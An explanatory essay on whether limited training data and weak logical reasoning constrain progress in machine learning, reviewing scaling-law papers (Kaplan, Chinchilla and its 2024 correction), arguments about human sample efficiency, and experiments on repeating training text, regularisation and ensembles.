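# Do data and logical reasoning limit progress in machine learning?

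## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns the rules for a task from examples, instead of people writing them out. Since 2012 its dominant form has been deep learning, which uses neural networks. These are layers of simple connected units, and training changes the strengths of the connections until the network gives the right outputs. Deep learning is now used in programs that recognise speech, translate, write software and hold conversations. Throughout its rise, people have argued that it will soon slow down, often for one of two reasons. The first is that learning from examples takes a great many of them, and the supply is finite. The second is that a system built to pick up patterns cannot do logic, meaning that it cannot reach a conclusion through a chain of steps that each follow from what came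 before.

Together, these reasons amount to the claim that access to data and the ability to perform logic limit progress in machine learning. The claim in this form can't be attributed to any one author, and loose versions of it are consistent with almost any result.

### How a language model is made

Most of the dispute now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has many billions of them. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train or run a model.

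The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by an international expert panel, describes the stages in which developers build such a model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. Developers measure how well it predicts by its loss. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 1.39 for one quarter, and 0 for certainty. A lower average loss on text the model has not seen means better predictions. Developers call the pretrained model a base model.

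After pretraining, developers train the model further. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Where answers can be checked, as in mathematics or programming, an automatic check can decide the reward. Many models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. The panel reports that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from these later methods and from extra compute when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more compute in pretraining. This shift matters for both halves of the claim, because worries about the supply of text are mainly about pretraining, and reinforcement learning is meant to improve the step-by-step work that critics thought networks could not do.

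### Where the two halves come from

In *Deep Learning*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) included both data and reasoning in a list of ten concerns about the method. The first was that deep learning needs a lot of data. A person who is told that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 knows at once whether she has any. Marcus argued that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a definition and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples. A later concern was inference that goes beyond what a text states, either by combining several sentences or by drawing on background knowledge. For example, a reader who can tell "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary" knows who is leaving. In his judgement, no deep learning system of the time could draw open-ended inferences with anything like human accuracy.

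He traced many of these troubles to one weakness, which he had found in experiments in 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks copied the even numbers they had seen and some they had not, but they failed on every odd number, turning 15 into 14, for example. Every even number ends in a binary 0, so training never required the last output unit to switch on. The networks can be described either as missing a very simple rule that a person would have grasped from a few examples, or as lacking the data that would have taught it. Much of the later dispute is about which description is better.

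Marcus did not predict that data would run out. He complained of how much the method needs, and he wanted other techniques alongside it.

Walid Saba's *Did We Just Replace the 'Knowledge Bottleneck' With a 'Data Bottleneck'?* traces the dispute back to early AI systems, which applied explicit logic to hand-written rules. These systems were brittle and never had enough rules, a problem researchers called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. In the early 1990s, many researchers turned to data, hoping that programs would discover the rules themselves. Saba argues that this only replaced one bottleneck with another. He mentions some studies in which data scientists spend almost 80% of their time preparing data, and says that changing one pixel or one character can still make the finished model misclassify its input. His objection concerns the labour of preparing data more than the supply of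 it. It applies better to hand-labelled data sets than to pretraining, which uses unlabelled text, although developers still do a lot of work to filter and clean that text.

The worry about the supply of data arose with large language models. The news site The Decoder reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference in 2024 that "we have but one internet" while compute keeps growing, and spoke of "peak data". Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* gives data an even larger role. It argues that each of four major breakthroughs opened up a new source of data. The first was AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, which opened up the labelled pictures of the ImageNet collection.

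In a 2023 series, Brian Chau argued that the methods behind progress in hardware, algorithms and data follow S-curves, steep in the middle and flat at the top, and that they have mostly stagnated or will do so within ten years. He gave artificial general intelligence, a system able to do nearly all economically valuable tasks at roughly human cost, less than a 5% chance of arriving by 2043. His argument about hardware is based on gains that engineers can make only once, such as replacing automatically translated chip instructions with ones written specially for machine learning. Because his forecast also covers hardware and algorithms, the slowdown he expected would not by itself show that data was the cause.

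*Will scaling work?* (2023), an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, links the data and reasoning halves of the claim most closely. It is a debate between two invented characters, a Skeptic and a Believer, and the Skeptic makes the link. The Skeptic estimates that training an AI able to write a scientific paper would take about 10³⁵ FLOP and, by the usual rule for dividing compute between model size and data, 100,000 times more data than seems to exist. The Skeptic allows that better algorithms, repeated reading of the same text and data from images might each help once, but says that none of them grows exponentially as the demand for data does. The Skeptic also argues that models reason only in a mediocre way after taking in the equivalent of 20,000 years of human input, which indicates that they are not generalising at all, so even two billion years' worth might not be enough.

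The Believer replies that anyone whose main objection is a shortage of data has conceded that a very simple method would have produced a human-level mind if the internet were bigger. The Believer adds that reinforcement learning may overcome the shortage. If a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, that success can be rewarded, and the success rate can then rise. The Skeptic answers that nobody has shown that reinforcement learning adds to a model's underlying abilities rather than bringing out those it already had. Patel gave the Skeptic a 30% chance of being right.

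The Believer's first reply reveals a tension between the two parts of the claim. Poor reasoning is not a separate limit if more text would fix it, and running out of text hardly matters for reasoning if no amount of text would. Both parts can be true if they concern different skills, or if better reasoning requires both a change of method and data that the internet does not contain.

### Binding constraints, ceilings and drags

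An input limits progress, or is the *binding constraint*, when increasing it alone would improve performance more for the cost than increasing any other input alone.

Suppose a laboratory has two hundred pictures of handwritten digits, twenty of each, and enough compute to train a network of any size for as long as it likes. The network would soon label all two hundred pictures correctly, and more compute would then help very little. If none of the twenty sevens has a crossbar, the network may still misread sevens that do. Two thousand new pictures would help immediately, so the limit in this case is data. If the laboratory instead had a million pictures but only one minute on an old laptop, the limit would be compute.

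Even in this toy case, the laboratory can use compute to make something like more data. It can shift its pictures, vary their brightness and train on the altered copies, much as the builders of the 2012 ImageNet network did. These changes won't produce a crossbar, though, and experiments are needed to find out how well such substitutes work.

A binding constraint may be a ceiling or a drag. Under a ceiling, progress stops no matter how much anyone spends. Carlini, in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, calls this probably the most common critique of language models, and illustrates it with someone who builds ever taller towers and gets closer to the moon but never reaches it. Under a drag, progress continues but each step takes more resources than the last. Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* suggests something like this. It describes severe diminishing returns to giving language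 models additional data sets, and compares the models to a person who has already read and understood ten well-selected books on economics.

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, also argues for a drag. It concludes that data shortages would slow a period in which AI improves its own software, but would not stop progress from accelerating. It also claims that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more high-quality internet text, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. Forethought asserts this comparison without measuring it. But if this is even possible, an unbroken trend cannot refute a drag, because nobody has observed how fast progress would have been with more text. An unbroken trend does count against a ceiling at any level that systems have since passed.

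### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought also divides data shortages into three kinds, which the digits can illustrate. A shortage of quantity means the collection has too few examples of a kind it already contains, such as too few sevens. A shortage of quality means the examples demonstrate the skill poorly, perhaps because the pictures are blurred or half the labels are wrong. A shortage of coverage means the skill does not appear at all, as when the collection contains no sevens.

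Counts of the words on the internet mostly measure the quantity of data, and a large data set can still have poor coverage. Forethought's example is a data set that could contain many finished spreadsheet financial models but nothing that shows, step by step, how an analyst builds one. Similarly, in research there is abundant computer code to learn from but much less material that demonstrates good judgement about which experiment to run. Marcus's copying networks also had a coverage problem, which more even numbers would not have fixed.

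### What it means to fail at logic

"Cannot perform logic" is just as ambiguous. It may mean that no setting of the network's parameters would let it carry out the reasoning, that such a setting exists but training does not find it, or that the trained model can reason but does so only some of the time.

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) separates the first two meanings using a very small problem. Each puzzle lists facts ("Alice is smart") and rules ("If smart, evil") and asks whether another statement follows, in at most six steps. The paper uses BERT, an early language model that is small by present standards. It first proves, by working out the parameters by hand, that the network can compute the answers. A BERT of *n* layers can solve every such puzzle that takes up to *n* − 2 steps, and the hand-built version solved puzzles of up to ten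 steps without error.

Zhang and colleagues then trained an ordinary BERT on several hundred thousand puzzles, which they generated in two ways. One method picked the facts and rules first and worked out what followed. The other first decided which statements would be true, then picked facts and rules to match. Both kinds of puzzle used the same logic, but a model trained on the first kind scored 95.5% on new six-step puzzles of that kind and 57.3% on six-step puzzles of the second kind, where guessing would score about 50%. They attribute this to statistical cues the model had learned, such as the number of rules in a puzzle, because any given statement is more likely to follow when there are more rules.

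High scores are therefore weaker evidence of reasoning than they seem. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020) reported 99% accuracy on a similar task, and up to 95% on questions that needed more steps than any in training, as evidence that transformers, the network design behind BERT and today's language models, can learn to reason with rules. A model that reasons would be expected to score this well, but a model with good enough shortcuts might too, as long as the test puzzles resemble the training ones. Zhang and colleagues' own result is narrow, since their BERT had to answer at once, with no chain of thought. *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) returned to the same puzzles, whose training examples had given only the answer "true" or "false", and added the steps of each proof. This in effect treated the earlier failure as the result of a gap in the training data.

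Unreliable reasoning shows a different pattern, in which a model answers a question correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another. Marcus cites an experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added irrelevant sentences to the passages that sixteen question-answering models had to read. The models' mean accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. The experiment tested reading more than logic, but the same pattern applies to logical reasoning.

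These failures have different remedies. A network that cannot compute something needs a new design or room to write out its steps. If the network could compute it but did not learn it in training, different training or data may work, so the limit on reasoning may be partly a limit on data. A network that reasons unreliably may need only several attempts and a way to check the answers.

### Rival constraints and the pattern to look for

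Progress can also slow for reasons other than data or logic. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, examined electric power, chip manufacturing, data and the unavoidable delays within a training run. Power and chips were the biggest obstacles, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* adds investor sentiment and tight regulation to the credible causes of a slowdown. Investors matter because the sums are large. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compared with $433 million in 2023. A lack of new ideas for algorithms can also slow progress, and it can be mistaken for a lack of data because a better algorithm gets the same skill from less data.

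A useful test changes one input, keeps the others fixed, and scores reasoning separately from knowledge. The table lists the expected results. "Both bind" means that data limits some skills and logical reasoning limits others.

| | More compute, same data | More or better data, same compute | Long or unfamiliar chains of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data binds | Gains soon fade | Large gains, in reasoning too if the data shows the steps | Accuracy rises once the training data covers such problems |
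| Logic binds | Gains in knowledge and on familiar problems only | Gains in knowledge and on familiar problems only | Accuracy falls towards guessing, whatever the data |
| Both bind | Gains soon fade | Knowledge improves and reasoning does not | Accuracy stays low until the method changes |
| Neither binds | Steady gains | Smaller gains than the same money buys elsewhere | Accuracy keeps rising, and any slowdown follows chips, power, money or algorithms |

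## What scaling laws say about the role of data

Developers routinely run a version of this test to decide how to use their compute. They train many small models that differ in size and amount of training text, measure each model's loss on new text, and fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the results. If the curve holds, developers can use it to predict the loss of a far larger model before training it. The curve's shape shows how much of a model's loss comes from having too little data and how much from having too few parameters.

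### How to divide the compute

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss followed a power law in each input, as long as the other inputs were plentiful. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, and doubling the data multiplied it by about 0.94, whatever the starting amount. Each doubling requires a larger increase than the last, so under a power law progress becomes harder but doesn't reach a fixed limit.

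"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimated how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data, and concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." By its estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text.

The same paper contains an early argument for a ceiling on performance. Under this rule, data grows so slowly that the loss predicted from compute eventually falls below the lowest loss that much data allows. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. They conjectured that a transformer at this point would have extracted all the reliable information in natural language. Developers have since trained on well over a trillion tokens, but this hardly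 tests the conjecture, because later work overturned the rule behind it.

That work was *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three analyses, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each, so larger models were trained on less text. At each budget, loss fell as model size increased, then rose once the models were too large to be trained on enough text. As the budget grew, the best model size and the best amount of text rose at almost the same rate. The other two analyses gave similar results, so doubling a model's size calls for roughly double the text.

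Hoffmann and colleagues checked this against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss on every part of a large collection of test texts. It also scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb.

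Part of the disagreement with Kaplan came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it as a run proceeds, and Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, whatever the amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the loss partway through such a run, while the learning rate is still high, is higher than the loss of a run planned to stop there. Short runs therefore looked worse than they should have, which made it seem that models trained with little compute needed a lot of text and that this need grew slowly as compute increased. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), others have since reproduced the Chinchilla result and found it robust to sizeable perturbations.

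The choice between the two rules matters a lot for the claim that data will run short. With a hundred times the compute, the amount of training text should grow about 3.5 times under Kaplan's exponents and ten times under Hoffmann's. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with ten trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens. The Skeptic in Patel's 2023 dialogue used the same kind of rule to estimate a 100,000-fold shortage.

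Actual demand for text can be higher still. The 20-to-1 ratio gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but smaller models take less compute to run, so developers often train them on far more text than that. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter.

### The Chinchilla formula and its correction

In their third analysis, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a single formula to all their runs:

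L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. For example, nobody can be sure how the sentence "My sister's name is" will continue. The term A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited training text. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, because each parameter requires about two operations per token to make the prediction and about four more to calculate its adjustment.

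| Constants | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Corrected in 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) made the correction in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered the sizes, compute and losses of about 240 of the runs from a chart in the original paper, reading each loss from the colour of a dot, and refitted the formula. The published constants fit the data badly for two reasons. Hoffmann's fitting software stopped before reaching the best fit, as members of the original team later confirmed. The original paper also rounded *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data term by about 13% for a typical run.

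Because of the error, the published constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the other two analyses and the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. The corrected constants imply about 20, but they are less precise than their decimal places suggest, since the standard error on *B* is 1,293.

### What a bigger model can save

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its size term is 482.01/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478, or 0.081, and its data term is 2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658, or 0.075. Adding *E* gives a loss of 1.974.

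Doubling either Chinchilla's parameters or its training tokens would double the compute and lower the loss by about 0.017, so neither size nor data alone was limiting the model. If no more text were available, unlimited compute spent on larger models could remove only the size term of 0.081 under this formula. With more text, the loss could fall further, but slowly, since halving the data term takes about 6.7 times as much text.

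The formula also gives the most data that model size can replace. An infinitely large model has no size term, so its data term could rise to 0.157, the sum of Chinchilla's two terms, before its loss exceeded Chinchilla's. That is 2.08 times Chinchilla's data term. Because the data term falls slowly as text is added, the infinite model could match Chinchilla's loss with the text cut by a factor of 2.08 to the power 1/0.3658, or 7.4, from 1.4 trillion tokens to about 190 billion. With the published constants, the factor is 4.4.

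The same calculation gives very different answers for models that divide their compute differently:

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Data term | Cut in data with unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.1 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.4 times |
| Chinchilla | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 7.4 times |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,875 | 0.173 | 0.032 | about 170 times |

The last row is only an illustration, because the constants were fitted to Hoffmann's text and training methods, not Meta's. Most of the 170-fold reduction comes from undoing Meta's chosen imbalance between model size and amount of text. According to the formula, a model with the best balance of the two would reach the same loss with about 640 billion tokens, 23 times fewer than Llama was trained on.

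For models with the best balance between size and data, the ratio of the size term to the data term is *b*/*a*. The saving is therefore the same at every scale and equals (1 + *b*/*a*)^(1/*b*), which is 7.1 with the corrected constants and 8.5 with the published ones.

### People and language models

Patel based an argument on this calculation in June 2026, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He argues that the brain's larger size, a common explanation, is not enough to account for this difference. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, while Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. Larger models do learn more from each token, as Kaplan and colleagues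 found. But by his account, even infinitely many parameters would cut the need for data only about tenfold, whereas people are thousands to millions of times more efficient. He concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

His tenfold figure is about right for a balanced model. Even with unlimited parameters, the corrected formula gives a loss of 3.73 for a model trained on 200 million tokens. Such a model would give about a 2% probability to the token that actually comes next, compared with 14% for Chinchilla. The loss estimate is rough, because Hoffmann's smallest runs used 5 billion tokens and the formula may not hold so far below that.

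One objection is that the formula assumes the size and data terms simply add. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two large sets of training runs. Increasing size and text together lowered the loss by more than the separate gains would suggest, whereas under simple addition the benefit of extra parameters would be the same however much text the model read. The additive formula also made its largest errors where size and text were most out of balance, and an infinite model is the extreme case of that imbalance. Videau and colleagues therefore raised the sum of the two terms to a power, with fitted values between 0.31 and 0.45 on their main data (a power of 1 would mean simple addition). In one test on much larger runs, this reduced the average error from 5.17% to 0.70%.

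This is a flaw in the Chinchilla formula, but it gives little support to the idea that size can replace data. Raising the sum to a power changes the loss, but not how to calculate which combinations of model size and amount of text give equal losses. With the exponents that Videau and colleagues report, unlimited parameters would reduce the data a balanced model needs by a factor of between 2.6 and 8.6. Their results cast more doubt on *E*. In one set of runs, their formula lowered it from 0.45 to 0.03, because no run was large enough for the loss to level off, and a true floor could not be distinguished from a slow decline. *E* should therefore not be treated as a measured limit on what language models can learn.

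A broader objection is that these laws describe one way of learning. A commenter on *Chinchilla scaling already suggests the human brain is too big* called it "bizarre" to describe people with a function fitted to language models. By the 20-to-1 ratio, a brain with 100 trillion synapses would need 2 quadrillion tokens, ten million times what Patel thinks a person gets. The constants also change with the training method. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found that a stronger penalty on large parameters reduced their measure of the harm from rereading text by about 70%. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite work by Bi and colleagues in which better text called for fewer tokens per parameter, but the formula counts tokens without accounting for their quality or coverage.

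Patel could accept most of this, since he also thinks people learn differently from current models. His argument is a reason not to wait for larger versions of these models to become as efficient as people, but it doesn't rule out a better learning algorithm that could be.

There is also a dispute over whether sights and sounds count as human data. If they do, Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. That range includes the roughly 190 billion tokens an infinite model would need to match Chinchilla, but it is still below the tens of trillions used to train a balanced model. Patel's objection to counting them is that deaf and blind people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in even less language than his 200 million tokens. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes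 a similar point about disability. It also considers whether children learn efficiently because they choose what to explore. In theory that could explain the whole gap, but the essay notes that what children choose doesn't look especially informative.

Another possible explanation is that evolution gives a child the results of billions of years of learning, while a new model starts with nothing. Patel objects that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution is more likely to have supplied good settings and goals for learning than the knowledge itself. He seems right about stored knowledge, but good settings might greatly reduce the data a child needs, and nobody has measured by how much.

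Perhaps the fairest comparison is with a model that has already finished training. Such a model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. A commenter in *The sample efficiency black hole*, a Hacker News thread that crescit_eundo opened in June 2026, calls this the direct equivalent of human learning and says that a few examples, or even one, can be enough. The commenter concedes that the mechanism is crude and limited by how well models attend to long prompts. Patel had anticipated this kind of reply and argued that the inefficiency persists after pretraining. He says an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but thinks models do. The commenter says that models learn new programming languages from the prompt "just fine". Neither offers measurements, but researchers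 could settle the point by giving programmers and models the same short manual for an invented language and then the same tasks.

Patel doesn't expect poor sample efficiency to stop progress. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over billions of uses, so even a very inefficient learner may be worth building. Poor sample efficiency matters more in work that regularly involves problems unlike the training data, which he thinks includes software engineering.

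### Lower loss and better reasoning

All these calculations measure progress by loss, which is an average over every token in a text, and few tokens depend on logic. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a logical step, and a model raises the probability it gives that token from one half to nearly one. Its average loss falls by only 0.0007. The corrected formula puts the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla at 0.026, nearly forty times as much. A model could therefore become much better at logic with almost no change in its loss, or lower its loss a good deal by learning names, facts and phrases.

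Small gains in accuracy on single steps can also greatly improve success on long arguments. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a twenty-step argument 12% of the time, while 99% accuracy per step raises that to 82%. Kaplan and colleagues similarly warned that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

Lovelace and colleagues recently compared models' loss with their performance on 19 tasks, which tested language understanding more than reasoning. They trained nine models of 280 million to 2.2 billion parameters, three for each of three combinations of text and compute. In every combination, the model with the lowest loss also did best on the tasks. In two of the three, however, the model with the middle loss did slightly worse than the model with the highest. These reversals are small enough to be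 due to chance, but they suggest that loss is a better guide to large differences in performance than to small ones.

Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher across the board, but half of the eight benchmark subjects and tasks on which it did worse were in logic or mathematics. It beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse on four, two of which were formal logic and college mathematics. On the 62 BIG-bench tasks that Hoffmann and colleagues used, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla did worse on four of these tasks, two of which tested logical arguments and mathematical induction.

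Chinchilla did better, however, on other BIG-bench tasks that involve reasoning, including ones about the order of events and about what people know. The two models also differed in both size and training data, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Some logical tasks may benefit more from a larger model than from more text, in which case having fewer parameters would have hurt Chinchilla on those tasks despite its extra training data, but four tasks and one pair of models are too few to tell.

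## Experiments on training with scarce data

Developers who run short of new text can train on old text again, but the Chinchilla formula doesn't predict how much this helps because it treats every training token as new. To measure the benefit, researchers fix the amount of unique data, counting repeated text only once, and keep adding compute. If data is the binding constraint, the gains from extra compute should soon fade.

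### Reading the same text again

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers on subsets of a large collection of web text. The models had between 10 million and 8.7 billion parameters and trained for up to 1,500 epochs, or complete passes through their text. Most earlier large language models had trained for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against any repetition.

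In one comparison, two models with 8.7 billion parameters had the same amount of training, one on 178 billion distinct tokens used once and the other on 44 billion tokens used four times. The second model's final loss was only 0.5% higher. A smaller model's scores on 19 language tasks also hardly changed with up to about four passes over the data, but began to drop with more.

To predict the value of further repetition, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller number, the effective data:

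D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here *U* is the number of unique tokens and *R* is the number of repeats after the first reading, so four epochs means *R* = 3. *R\** controls how fast repeats lose their value, and the best fit to 182 of the runs put it at about 15.4. For one trillion unique tokens, the formula gives:

| Times read | Tokens processed | Effective data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
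| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion |
| 40 | 40 trillion | 15.2 trillion |
| Without limit | Unlimited | 16.4 trillion |

The first few repeats are therefore almost as good as new text. But as the last row shows, a model that rereads the trillion tokens any number of times can't do better than a model of the same size that reads 16.4 trillion different tokens once.

Models that Muennighoff and colleagues trained for 44 epochs did much worse than the formula predicts, so the 40-epoch row is optimistic. In the formula, the value of a repeat can fall to zero but never below it, and they left out most of the runs in which extra epochs raised the loss. They expected better training settings to prevent such failures. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports that loss starts to rise if a model repeats a data set too many times.

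In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated tokens without assuming a formula for it. They trained models on repeated text, then worked out how much fresh text a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss. Suppose a model trained on one billion tokens for four epochs reaches the same loss as one trained on 3.4 billion fresh tokens. Its three billion repeated tokens were worth 2.4 billion fresh ones, or 0.8 of a fresh token each on average. In their main experiments, on models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one.

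The average value of a repeated token fell to one half after about five epochs for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio, and after about ten epochs for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong's fitted rule would give about 16 epochs at Llama 3 8B's ratio of 1,875 tokens per parameter, but that ratio is far outside the range they tested.

Larger models tolerate less repetition of the same text. With the amount of unique text held fixed, Chai and Xiong found that the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found a similar pattern when they mixed 100 million tokens of specialist text with general web text. On a collection of mathematical writing, a model with 50 million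 parameters did better with sixteen readings than with eight. A model with 520 million parameters had a loss about 0.5 lower with eight readings than with sixteen, despite half as much training. A developer who used small models to choose the number of epochs could therefore pay more for a worse large model.

The arrangement of the repeats matters too. When Chai and Xiong repeated each chunk of text several times in a row, instead of spreading the repeats over the whole run, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hernandez and others in which repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times significantly harmed the model.

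### Stronger regularisation and ensembles

Too much repetition causes overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Regularisation methods discourage this. A common one is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if training on the data keeps enlarging it.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With the usual weight decay, the best loss was about 3.75. Adding epochs or parameters eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers then retuned the settings for each model size and found that the larger models needed about thirty times the usual weight decay. With the retuned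 settings, the loss kept falling as the models grew, and the researchers estimated that an infinitely large model would reach 3.43.

Ensembles improved the results further. In an ensemble, several models train separately on the same text, and a program averages their predictions. Two models with 300 million parameters each can do better than one with 600 million, possibly because each model picks up different patterns and the average draws on more of them. The estimated loss for an unlimited number of models of unlimited size was 3.17.

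Kim and colleagues calculated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match this. That figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models, so the results from models they actually trained are more solid. For a single model with 1.4 billion parameters, the factor was 2.09, and for an ensemble of five such models it was 3.75. These savings come on top of those from repetition, because the standard method already repeated the text as many times as was useful.

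Most of the extra computation goes into training rather than use. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models write new text, then trained one 300-million-parameter model on both that text and the original. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

The same methods worked on mathematics. Kim and colleagues gave a model with 3 billion parameters further training on mathematical text, using 4 billion of the 73 billion tokens in an existing collection. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while a single model trained in the usual way on the whole collection averaged 39.2%. The researchers describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. However, part of the gain came from updating the parameters after smaller batches of text, which raised the average from 30.6% to 34.5% without any repetition or ensemble. The model trained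 on all 73 billion tokens didn't use these smaller batches.

Later work has tried to turn these findings into a formula. In the simplest version proposed by Lovelace and colleagues, repeated tokens count in full as training, but each repeat adds a penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/(U(1 + R))ᵇ + P·R·N/U

The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the amount of unique text. *P* depends on the training method, and stronger weight decay makes *P* much smaller. Under a more flexible version of this formula, further repetition makes the model worse once the compute budget passes a certain point, and the extra compute is better used to train a larger model with fewer passes over the text.

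Lovelace and colleagues tested this advice by training three models on 500 million unique tokens with a fixed amount of compute. The Chinchilla formula gave a model with 700 million parameters trained for ten epochs, which reached a loss of about 3.02. Muennighoff's formula gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs, for a loss of about 2.96. Lovelace and colleagues' own formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, for a loss of about 2.88.

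Muennighoff and colleagues advised putting slightly more of any extra compute into epochs than into parameters. Lovelace and colleagues, whose analysis gave different advice, trace the disagreement to the constants in Muennighoff's analysis, which came from Hoffmann's training runs. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in loss among Muennighoff's own single-epoch runs. Constants fitted to the single-epoch runs explained 99%, and with them the two analyses gave the same advice.

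Results also conflict on whether more compute always helps. With 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted curves reach their lowest loss at 164 million parameters and about five epochs, after which any extra compute within the range they tested makes the model worse. Kim and colleagues found no such turning point among the sizes they trained, probably because they retuned the weight decay for every size, while Chai and Xiong kept one training method throughout. If so, the turning point depends on the training method and can be moved. However, Kim's losses still level off, so better regularisation raises the limit set by the data without removing it.

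### Masked and left-to-right models

Ordinary language models predict tokens from left to right, whereas masked diffusion models learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens. Because different tokens are hidden each time, every epoch gives the model a different prediction task from the same text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared the two kinds of model on repeated text. The left-to-right models did better at first but soon began to overfit, and the diffusion models overtook them with enough compute.

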